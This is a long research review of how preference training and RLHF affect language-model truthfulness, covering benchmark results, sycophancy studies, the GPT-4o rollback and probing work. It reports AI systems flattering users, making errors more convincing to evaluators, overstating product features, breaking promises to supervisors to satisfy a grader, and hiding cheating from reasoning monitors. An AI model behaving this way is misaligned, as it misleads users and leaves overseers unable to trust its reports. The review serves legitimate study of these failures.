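A rater who shares a misconception can't correct it without looking it up. *WebGPT* (2021), an earlier OpenAI project, made checking easier. It used a version of GPT-3 that could search the web through a text-based browser and cite what it found, and raters could see those sources when they compared its answers. A rater who thought Sydney was the capital of Australia could learn from the cited page that the capital is Canberra.

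OpenAI first trained WebGPT to imitate people using a browser, and then trained a reward model on human comparisons of answers. To answer a question, WebGPT wrote several candidates and gave the one that the reward model scored highest, so the improvement from human feedback came partly from this selection.

Larger WebGPT models gave truthful and informative answers significantly more often than smaller ones, which wasn't true of GPT-3. Some of this improvement probably came from the larger models having more candidate answers to choose from. The largest WebGPT model used about 3,700 times as much computation per answer as the smallest, compared with about 230 times for GPT-3. WebGPT could also look up facts that GPT-3 had never learned, so its results can't show how much feedback would achieve without a search engine. They are good evidence for giving raters sources, though raters who rely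 on sources will also pass on any mistakes in them.

GPT-4 had no browser in its TruthfulQA tests. According to OpenAI's 2023 report, it did much better than GPT-3.5 only after post-training with RLHF, which left its average exam score about the same. So post-training made GPT-4 much better at avoiding popular myths without making it noticeably more knowledgeable. Because OpenAI didn't publish the details of that training, it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from human comparisons.

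### What recent open models show

Developers of open models publish more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the research institute Ai2, reports scores from before and after preference training with DPO. The scores cover a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA and PopQA, a set of short factual questions, many about obscure subjects.

| OLMo 2 model | TruthfulQA before DPO | TruthfulQA after DPO | PopQA before DPO | PopQA after DPO |
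|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 42.1 | 46.4 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| 7B | 48.6 | 56.0 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| 13B | 57.1 | 63.9 | 29.4 | 29.0 |
| 32B | 61.3 | 73.5 | 35.4 | 36.4 |

Scores on misconceptions rose by 4 to 12 points, while scores on factual recall never changed by more than one point. Hedging can't explain the gains, because the models weren't writing their own answers. We would expect these results if preference training mostly changes which answer a model favours and doesn't change its factual knowledge.

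However, the preferences came from GPT-4o rather than people. It rated answers from a pool of 20 models for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and the answer with the highest average became the preferred one. Two of those four criteria concern truth, which is more weight than InstructGPT's raters were told to give it. The results show what preference training can do when the judge is very knowledgeable and puts a lot of weight on truth, but they are weaker evidence of what it can do with ordinary raters.

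The criteria used to judge answers seem to affect whether preference training makes a model more truthful. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), standard direct preference optimization (DPO) lowered a model's score on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness from 0.500 to 0.472. A version of DPO that also used labels for whether each answer was factual raised it to 0.585.

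In the reasoning models from Ai2's next release, however, DPO raised PopQA scores by about four points. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports an increase from 33.1 to 37.0 for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 20.8 to 24.7 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Repeated runs on PopQA usually differ by a small fraction of a point, so these gains aren't noise. The developers paired preferred answers from another model, Qwen3 32B, with deliberately worse ones.

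The contrast between good and bad answers probably taught Olmo 3 something more general than new facts, perhaps how to reason its way to a fact it already had. The evidence is that its overall performance got worse when the developers trained it to imitate answers like Qwen's. The larger model lost the whole gain in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, and finished at 31.9.

The comparisons in these tables start after supervised fine-tuning. As of late 2026, studies that compare finished models with their base models still have conflicting results. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked models for facts such as the area of a lake or the city where somebody died. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684 and the post-trained version 0.568, each tested with a method designed to suit it. When both versions were tested with the same method,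 the gap shrank to 0.085. This same-method gap was just as large for Gemma 3 12B, but only 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and zero for Gemma 2 27B.

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) got the opposite result with questions that call for a list of three to ten facts. Post-training raised the score of Qwen 3.5 9B from 4.9% to 8.3%, and that of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B from 8.6% to 13.4%, although the base models had the advantage of examples in their prompts. But the scoring program has to pick out the items in each list, and the base models made formatting mistakes more often, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

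*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of real-world statistics. The post-trained model did at least as well as its base model in all six pairs, though every model did poorly. One of the pairs was Gemma 3 27B, whose score had dropped sharply after post-training in Khalil and Mourad's test. Whether post-training helps or harms factual recall evidently depends on the test as well as the model. All three studies measure the effect of post-training as a whole, so none isolates the effect of human feedback.

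### Teaching facts or drawing them out

OpenAI favoured the second explanation when it announced InstructGPT. It suggested that training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt, because post-training had used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. For the largest model, Ouyang and colleagues reported 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised stage and 60 for RLHF, together 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

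A small amount of training limits how much a model can learn, but it is enough to teach a few hundred corrections. The topics of the feedback are better evidence of where the correct answers came from. Only about an eighth of the customers' prompts in the comparison data were open questions, and nearly half asked the model to write something. Raters were also generally supposed to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked. They are unlikely to have corrected most of the myths in TruthfulQA, so the improvement must largely have carried over from feedback on other topics. That could produce correct answers only if the model already had the correct information.

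Larger models gain more from human feedback, which also suggests that feedback draws out knowledge a model already has, since larger models have more of it. The results for GPT-4 and OLMo 2 are further evidence, because both models improved on questions about misconceptions while their scores on exams or factual recall stayed nearly flat.

If this explanation is right and GPT-3 had the answers, a good prompt should have brought out at least some of them. But the prompt for truthfulness mostly made GPT-3 less committal, and hardly changed its share of answers that were both true and informative. OpenAI's claim allows for this, because it is about abilities that are hard to reach with prompts alone. That also makes the claim hard to test, because an ability that appears only after training looks much the same as one that the training created.

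Teaching may also have played a larger part in later models. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and the myths in it are well known. Developers who collect hundreds of thousands of answers for post-training will probably include some that debunk these myths, even without meaning to.

Some of InstructGPT's gain in truthfulness came from replacing false claims with vague ones, which took neither new knowledge nor better use of existing knowledge. The automatic scores make it hard to say how much. Vagueness can't explain OLMo 2's multiple-choice results.

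Current evidence suggests that feedback improves models' answers on misconceptions more by drawing out what they already know than by teaching them new facts. If so, this kind of feedback should do little for facts that the base model never learned. For example, training a model to prefer true answers won't give it Anna Weber's birthday unless a rater supplies the date or the model can look it up.

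## When has human feedback made models less truthful?

Human feedback makes a model less truthful when raters prefer false answers to admissions of ignorance or unwelcome corrections. Researchers have observed this in reading comprehension, programming and ordinary chat, and a related failure led OpenAI to withdraw an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. But some of the untruthfulness that people blame on human preferences appears earlier in training, when a model learns to imitate example answers or even when it only predicts text.

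### When a confident guess pays

Raters can mark an answer down only for errors they notice. Suppose a model is 30% sure of its best answer to a question, and can either state it confidently or say that it doesn't know. Raters approve all correct answers, the 60% of wrong answers whose errors they miss, and half of all admissions of ignorance. They will then approve the confident guess 72% of the time (the 30% when it is right, plus 60% of the 70% when it is wrong). They approve the admission only 50% of the time, so training on approval teaches the model to guess.

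Raters would have to catch about 71% of errors before honesty paid better. In general, if $p$ is the chance that the guess is right, $d$ the share of errors that raters detect and $a$ the share of admissions they approve, guessing wins whenever

$$p + (1-p)(1-d) > a, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad d < \frac{1-a}{1-p}$$

Developers could reduce the share of errors raters need to catch by telling them to rate admissions of ignorance more favorably. If raters approved 80% of these admissions, they would need to catch only 29% of errors. Almost any guess at Anna Weber's birthday is wrong, so raters who approve half of all admissions would need to catch about half of the invented dates. That is hard, because one date looks as plausible as another.

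The numbers in the example are invented, and RLHF learns from comparisons between answers instead of judgments of single answers. The example also treats $d$ as fixed. In practice, a model can win more approval by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that raters are less likely to catch, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Mistakes that people miss

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes mistakes harder to catch. They used two tasks with answer keys to compare what people approved with what was correct. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The models had about 7 billion parameters and had learned to imitate good answers or programs before RLHF.

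For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model built from people's judgments of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to build a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the problem's two simplest tests. People checking programs also relied on a few simple tests, and their verdicts matched the results of those two tests almost as well as they matched one another.

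Wen and colleagues then hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs. These evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether they were judging a model from before or after RLHF. RLHF barely changed how often the models were correct, but the evaluators approved their work more often and judged it less accurately:

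| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Errors approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. With the reward model for this task, the evaluators did worse than chance. In the worked example, if evaluators approved 70.2% of errors instead of 46.7%, a guess with a 30% chance of being right would be approved 79% of the time instead of 63%.

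Before RLHF, a model's argument for a wrong answer was often irrelevant or inconsistent. In one case, the model began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After RLHF, it defended one answer throughout and sounded authoritative. On a question about open-access journals, a model made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote. In one example, the evaluator accepted the program written after RLHF, although it passed only 26.8% of the problem's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before.

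The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they weren't getting lazier. The time limit matters more, because a passage of 5,000 tokens takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read, and nobody could check an argument against the whole text in three minutes. With unlimited time, people might have caught many more of the errors.

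It is unclear whether the models were being dishonest. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had almost perfectly detected deliberately trained sabotage in another model, but it did little better than chance on these models. The models may have had no internal sign that their answers were wrong, and may just have become better at arguing for whatever they had picked. Or the probe may have been poorly suited to the task, since it was based on "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you a helpful AI?"

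### What general preference data teaches

Accuracy can also fall outright. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) on about 100,000 comparisons from HH, a public Anthropic dataset that covers general helpfulness and harmlessness. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied RLHF to one copy and DPO to another.

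On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, accuracy fell by an average of 25% in relative terms across the four models and both methods, equivalent to a score dropping from 40% to 30%. Most of the fall came from supervised fine-tuning, before the models were trained on comparisons between better and worse answers.

In InstructGPT's training, contractors wrote the example answers for that stage. Here, each example was whichever of two machine-written answers a rater had preferred, even if both were poor. For instance, one prompt asks for the best-selling candy in the US. The preferred answer suggests that the user might want a kind of candy instead, and adds that there is a lot of candy. The rejected answer claims that the data isn't public. Used as a comparison, this pair teaches a model only that one evasion is better than the other, but supervised fine-tuning teaches it to write the preferred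 evasion. Li and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate training data that could harm truthfulness.

Model size may help explain why InstructGPT's score on TruthfulQA rose instead, since its smallest version didn't improve. Li and colleagues expect larger models to follow the trend they found, because earlier work suggested that larger models aren't inherently more trustworthy. For truthfulness, the largest InstructGPT's gain is evidence against that expectation.

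The test format probably matters too, because hedging could raise InstructGPT's score but not the scores of these models. Random guessing among four or five options scores 20% to 25%, so a relative fall of a quarter may be only a few percentage points for a weak model. A small model that has just learned to chat may also get worse at picking answers from a list without favouring myths more.

However, small models do not always score lower on multiple-choice truthfulness tests after preference training. The smallest OLMo 2 model improved on one after DPO with a judge that scored truthfulness, although those figures leave out the effect of supervised fine-tuning, which did most of the harm in Li and colleagues' models. The training data still looks like the most likely cause of the fall in those models' scores. Li and colleagues describe datasets of this kind as crowd-sourced, with no explicit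 consideration of truthfulness. A direct test would be to train the same models on preferences selected for truth and see whether their scores still fall.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness portion of that dataset to see whether raters preferred sycophantic answers. An answer is sycophantic if it fits the user's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or less assertive, and a statistical model predicted the raters' choices from the labels. It was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

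Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer a rater would choose. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal, but these two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but RLHF can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. Suppose two answers differ only in that one agrees with the user, and raters prefer that one 56% of the time. The difference in reward is $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{0.24/0.02}$, which is more than 100,000. The actual effect is much smaller because real training stops well short of the optimum and the reward model also scores the other features.

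Sharma and colleagues used the reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. As the sets grew, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. When they preceded each answer with a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for the truth, the answers that the same reward model scored highest were more truthful. The reward model could evidently distinguish many of the truer answers, but without the request it sometimes scored a more agreeable answer higher.

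The study also tested five assistants, Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all long since replaced. GPT-4 correctly answered that China produced the most rice in 2020, but apologised and changed its answer to India when the user doubted it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. When the user suggested a wrong answer, even with the words "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. The assistants analysed a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's if the user attributed it to her, although they could name the real author when asked.

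Some deference is reasonable, since a user who objects may have information the model lacks. All five assistants had already been through post-training, so these tests can't show when the behaviour began.

### Sycophancy before RLHF

Early work found that large base models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, but a later test of OpenAI's base models found little or no such tendency. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the studies were measuring two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished ones, on multiple-choice questions. Sometimes a wrong claim came before the question, and sometimes the user objected after the model had answered.

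They also separated how much a claim influences a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a base model favours Canberra over Sydney by 3 to 1, a post-trained model favours it by 100 to 1, and the words "I think the answer is Sydney" divide both odds by ten. The claim has the same influence on both models, but the base model switches to Sydney while the post-trained model still favours Canberra by 10 to 1. Post-training made the favoured answer's lead between two and twenty times larger on a logarithmic scale, so counting changed answers makes post-trained models look less sycophantic than they are.

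Claims in the prompt swayed every base model, and a professor's claim swayed it more than an unreliable stranger's. The researchers made ten comparisons of this kind for each finished model and its base model on four datasets, and the two agreed in 196 of 200 cases. We would expect text prediction to favor experts, since a document that contains an expert's answer will often go on to repeat it. But much of the effect doesn't require deference, since just mentioning an answer as one of the options had between half and all of the influence of a professor's endorsement.

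Pushback had a different effect. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", three base models mostly kept their correct answers, giving up at most 20% of them at nearly every level of certainty. Finished models gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. If the user named a wrong alternative, the post-trained models adopted it 61% to 100% of the time, and several did so almost regardless of how sure they had been. (The base version of Llama 3.1 also adopted it about half the time, so base models aren't immune.)

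Giving in to pushback therefore seems to come from post-training, but not specifically from human preferences, since it was already present after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in the Tülu 3 models, while in the OLMo 2 models it grew at every stage. The study could not establish which part of the training was responsible. Other researchers got different results in 2026. One study that Yao and colleagues cite found that small base models dropped their answers about half the time when challenged, and another found that most of the increase came with preference training. The results from Yao and colleagues cover short exchanges in which models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered with a single letter.

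### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Preference signals can still make sycophancy much worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

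The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results with users. The measures in those user trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just trained the update on, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well.

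By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good.

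OpenAI published no figures on how often the updated model made false statements, and its explanation of the causes was preliminary. The case is good evidence that a reward based on approval can make a model more flattering in a single update. It is weaker evidence about factual accuracy, although telling someone that a bad plan is brilliant is also untruthful.

### Learning what the grader wants

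A model that aims at the truth behaves the same as one that aims at the grader's approval, as long as the grader rewards true answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished between these aims by changing what a model believed about its grader. The study used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

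They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task.

The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so whether it kept its promise depended mostly on what it had learned about the grader. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader generally grew during training. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

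This was one training run, and OpenAI's released models also go through safety training. The documents described an automated grader, so the study doesn't measure the effect of human raters. It suggests the problem is broader than human feedback. A model that seeks a grader's approval will produce falsehoods wherever the grader accepts them as true, whether the grader is a person or a program.

Punishing a model for admitting misconduct risks teaching it to leave the misconduct unmentioned. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which pressure on the model's written reasoning cut its mentions of cheating by 61%, while signs of actual cheating rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

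### Would better raters solve the problem?

One reply is that the fault lies with particular raters and datasets, and that human feedback works when people can recognise the truth and are told to reward it. WebGPT's raters, who could see its sources, are an example. Sharma and colleagues' experiment also supports this reply, since the same reward model selected more truthful answers when given a request for truth. So do the differences among the models that Yao and colleagues tested. After post-training, Qwen2.5 kept most of its firmly held answers when a user suggested a wrong one, so post-training needn't make a model give in every time.

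The most direct evidence comes from a further experiment in which Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect grader, which rewarded an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed all of the problem's tests. This time the models became more accurate, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. The models therefore learned to mislead people because convincing errors could be rewarded as correct answers, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

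But the imperfect rewards in that study weren't unusually bad. Chatbot Arena's votes were a widely accepted source of human feedback. The reward model for the reading task used judgments from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best, yet it produced the largest rise in wrong verdicts. The evaluators had passed a screening round and could earn more by being right. Better raters would catch a larger share of errors, but on hard questions even careful people may miss too many.

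Wen and colleagues could use a perfect grader only because both tasks came with an answer key. Developers rely on human judgment most where there is no key, and where they have little besides approval by which to judge whether training has worked. In this experiment, the models trained on correctness gained little approval or even lost some, partly because the reading model had learned to pick the right answer without learning to argue for it persuasively. A developer who compared the models by human approval alone would probably have chosen the ones that misled people more.

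## Does preference training change what a model knows or only what it says?

If a model makes more false statements after preference training, it may have lost information, or it may still have the information but report it less faithfully. Experiments since 2025 mostly suggest that models keep information about plain facts and that training changes what else influences their answers. The results are harder to interpret when a user has stated an opinion, because the model may then reach a different answer rather than hide the one it had.

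### A shop assistant that overstates

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots for an online shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot's prompt lists the features of three products, but the customer can't see the list. For the cheapest product, the researchers set the requested feature to present, absent or not specified, which gave 3,600 scenarios. Another language model then classified what the chatbot had told the customer.

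The chatbots were versions of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b that Liang, Hu and colleagues had trained for customer satisfaction in *RLHS* (2025). Llama-3.1-70B played the customer. In 10,000 training comparisons, it picked the more satisfactory of two conversations with different shops' chatbots, without finding out whether the product it chose had the feature. The feedback was simulated, but in a check on ten scenarios most people made the same choice as the simulated customer every time.

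The training made Llama-3-8b much more likely to claim that the feature was present:

| The chatbot's information | Claimed present, before → after | Left uncertain, before → after | Claimed absent, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

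Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. The odds of a positive claim by Llama-3-8b rose about 21-fold when its list left the feature unspecified and somewhat less, 16-fold, when the feature was absent and the claim contradicted the list.

Training seems to have rewarded these claims because customers gave their ratings before finding out what they had bought. Liang and colleagues also trained a version on choices that the simulated customer made after learning whether its purchase met the requirement. When 200 people tried the two chatbots, their average ratings straight after the conversation were almost the same, 3.74 out of 5 for the ordinary version and 3.69 for the other. Once buyers found out what they had bought, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71.

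### Statements and estimates

The table compares what the chatbot said with what its prompt contained. It can't show whether the trained model still registered that a feature was missing. Liang and colleagues therefore asked the model separately whether the product had the feature, yes or no, and took the probability of its reply as its internal estimate, $p$. They set $y$ to 1 if the chatbot had claimed the feature and 0 if it hadn't. Their "Bullshit Index", after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for truth, is

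$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average estimate when the chatbot claimed the feature, $\mu_0$ the average when it didn't, $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation of the estimates, $q$ the share of cases with a claim, and $r$ the correlation between estimates and claims. An index of 0 means claims follow the estimates perfectly, and 1 means they are unrelated. A consistent liar, who always states the opposite of its estimate, also scores 0, because its claims still depend on its estimates.

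Suppose a model's estimate is 0.9 for fifty products that have a feature and 0.1 for fifty that lack it. If it claims the feature only for the first fifty, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If, after training, it also claims the feature for forty of the others but its estimates stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. But if training had also raised its estimates for those forty products to 0.9, the index would still be 0.

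In the experiment, the index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The trained model asserted features much more often, especially where its own estimate was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than it had become confused about it.

"Indifference" may be the wrong word, though it is the most natural reading. The model in the worked example never denies a feature that a product has. It errs only in the direction that pleases customers, as Llama-3-8b mostly did. The index doesn't distinguish a bias towards good news from a real disregard for the facts.

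The estimates also have weaknesses. The researchers made the model answer yes or no even when its list didn't specify the feature, so it couldn't say that it didn't know. And a model trained to tell customers yes may be more likely to say yes to any question. Perhaps for that reason, the same kind of training made Llama-3-8b worse at judging whether other answers contained hallucinations. Liang and colleagues report that its accuracy fell from 57% to 50% on answers to questions and from 58% to 51% on summaries. The model was barely better than guessing before this training, but the drop is a reason not to assume that training for satisfaction doesn't harm a model's judgement.

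The facts in this experiment were also in the prompt, so the model only had to read them. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can misreport information in its prompt, but it provides little evidence about facts stored in the model's parameters during pretraining.

It also doesn't clearly compare a model that has had human feedback with one that hasn't. Neither paper names the exact versions of Llama that the training started from. Before the training, the chatbots already wrote like assistants, with openings such as "I'd be happy to help you with that", so they had probably learned to follow instructions. If they were Meta's own chat versions, they had also been through preference training, and the "before" figures of 20.9% and 11.8% already include its effects. The experiment would then show what a further round of training on customer satisfaction does to a finished assistant.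 That result is still striking, but it doesn't show whether the first round made the model more or less truthful.

Liang and colleagues also found that paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, became more common after training. One customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the chatbot named the two models that had one. Afterwards, it recommended a cheaper model whose filter type wasn't specified, praising its price and saying that it "may meet your requirement". On a scale where buying an unsuitable product counts as −1, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 before training and 0.89 after. The measurements of paltering may be unreliable, though, because another language model identified it, and people given the same kind of task agreed with each other only slightly.

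### Truth directions before and after post-training

For facts a model has learned from text, researchers can compare its internal activity before and after post-training. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, calculating truth directions in the same way as Marks and Tegmark. The directions in the base and post-trained models were very similar. The researchers then took probes trained on the base model and applied them to the post-trained one. They also added the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations, to make it label true statements false and false ones true. An effect of 1 would mean that the model became certain of the wrong label. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on a kind of statement left out of the training data, were:

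| Statements about | Accuracy, own probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical elements | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

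The base model's probe scored within about four points of the post-trained model's probe on every dataset, and did better on half of them. The base probe's direction steered the answers equally well.

Du and colleagues found a change in the refusal direction after post-training, but not in the truth direction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. When they removed its own refusal direction from its activations, it refused 1%. When they removed the base model's refusal direction instead, it still refused 95%. The method can therefore detect a change, which makes the similar results for truth more meaningful.

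Du and colleagues also examined where the models store facts. They swapped activations between true and false statements, as Marks and Tegmark had done, and mapped where this moved the model's answer towards "true". The maps for the base and post-trained versions of Llama correlated at 0.98 or higher on every dataset, although setting weak effects to zero in both maps probably raised the correlation. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when inserted into the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. This suggests that post-training adds new ways of representing facts while keeping the old ones usable.

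Post-training usually changes how confident a model is, but researchers couldn't find the source of this change. They examined a group of neurons in the last layer that make a model more or less confident without changing which answer it ranks first. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so the loss of calibration must come from somewhere else.

These results cover simple statements that the models only had to label true or false. A model can label such statements correctly and still give a wrong answer in conversation, when something other than the facts favours that answer.

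### Answers that please the user

Probes for factual truth are poor at detecting sycophantic answers, and Ying and colleagues compared their performance before and after post-training. They first asked a model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert user, such as a Stanford physics professor, and the answer this user favoured. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changed its answer to match the user's in 8.5% of cases. The researchers paired each changed answer with one the model gave to the same question from the same user when the user favoured the model's original answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting agreement.

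They measured success by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that the probe scores a random honest answer above a random sycophantic one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but 0.62 and 0.59 respectively in the post-trained versions.

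The effect is less robust in other models. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, it appeared only when the researchers penalised large weights in the probe more heavily. The base models' score of 0.74 is also too low for reliable lie detection.

A probe trained on examples of sycophancy still separated honest from sycophantic answers almost perfectly in the post-trained 70-billion-parameter model, so a lower score doesn't mean that post-training erased the difference. The direction that distinguished them had moved away from the one for ordinary facts.

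Ying and colleagues explain this with a "truthfulness spectrum", in which a model has many truth directions, some of which work for every kind of statement, some for a few kinds and some for only one. To separate them, the researchers trained a probe on all their data, removed the direction it found from the activations, and repeated this until they had several general directions. They then trained probes on what remained of the activations, one kind of data at a time. These probes were still accurate on their own kind but close to chance on the others. So a probe that works on every kind of data doesn't prove that the model has only one truth direction.

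Across 1,024 factual questions, steering with the general direction lowered the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 7%, while steering with directions specific to one kind of data raised them by about 5% on average. Both effects were small and mostly changed the model's confidence rather than which answer it favoured. The questions were also purely factual, which suited the directions that came from factual data. Still, a signal that detects falsehoods well may not help to prevent them.

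Post-training might also have lowered AUROC by making models easier to persuade, rather than more willing to say what they internally represent as false. A model that changes its answer after a physics professor disagrees may have changed its estimate as well. The new answer would then be mistaken but not dishonest, and a probe that scored it as true would be right about what the model represents.

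### How an opinion reaches the answer

Knowing what happens inside a model after it reads the user's opinion and before it answers can help us choose between those explanations. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced this process through attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. The study used science questions that the post-trained model answered correctly when asked plainly but got wrong after a user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

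They ran the model with the opinion, replaced one head's output with its output from the run without the opinion, and checked how far the correct answer recovered. A head could matter here because it carries the opinion or because it fetches whatever answer the model is about to give. To separate these roles, they repeated the procedure on prompts with no opinion but with the letters of two options swapped, which changes the correct letter. Heads that mattered in both tests were fetching answers, while those that mattered only when there was an opinion were carrying it.

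Around layer 12, the user's opinion began to affect the last position in the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. The answer began to form there only at layer 17. Replacing the output of four opinion heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%. Most of the same heads were involved when the user described an answer without using any of its words, so the heads weren't simply copying text.

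Both kinds of head already existed in the base model. The base and post-trained models shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest answer heads. A head has an effect of 1 if replacing its output fully restores the original answer. For the ten opinion heads that were strongest after post-training, the average effect rose from 0.051 to 0.116. For the ten strongest answer heads, it was 0.118 before and 0.117 after. Post-training seems to have increased the influence of the stated opinion while barely changing how the model retrieves answers.

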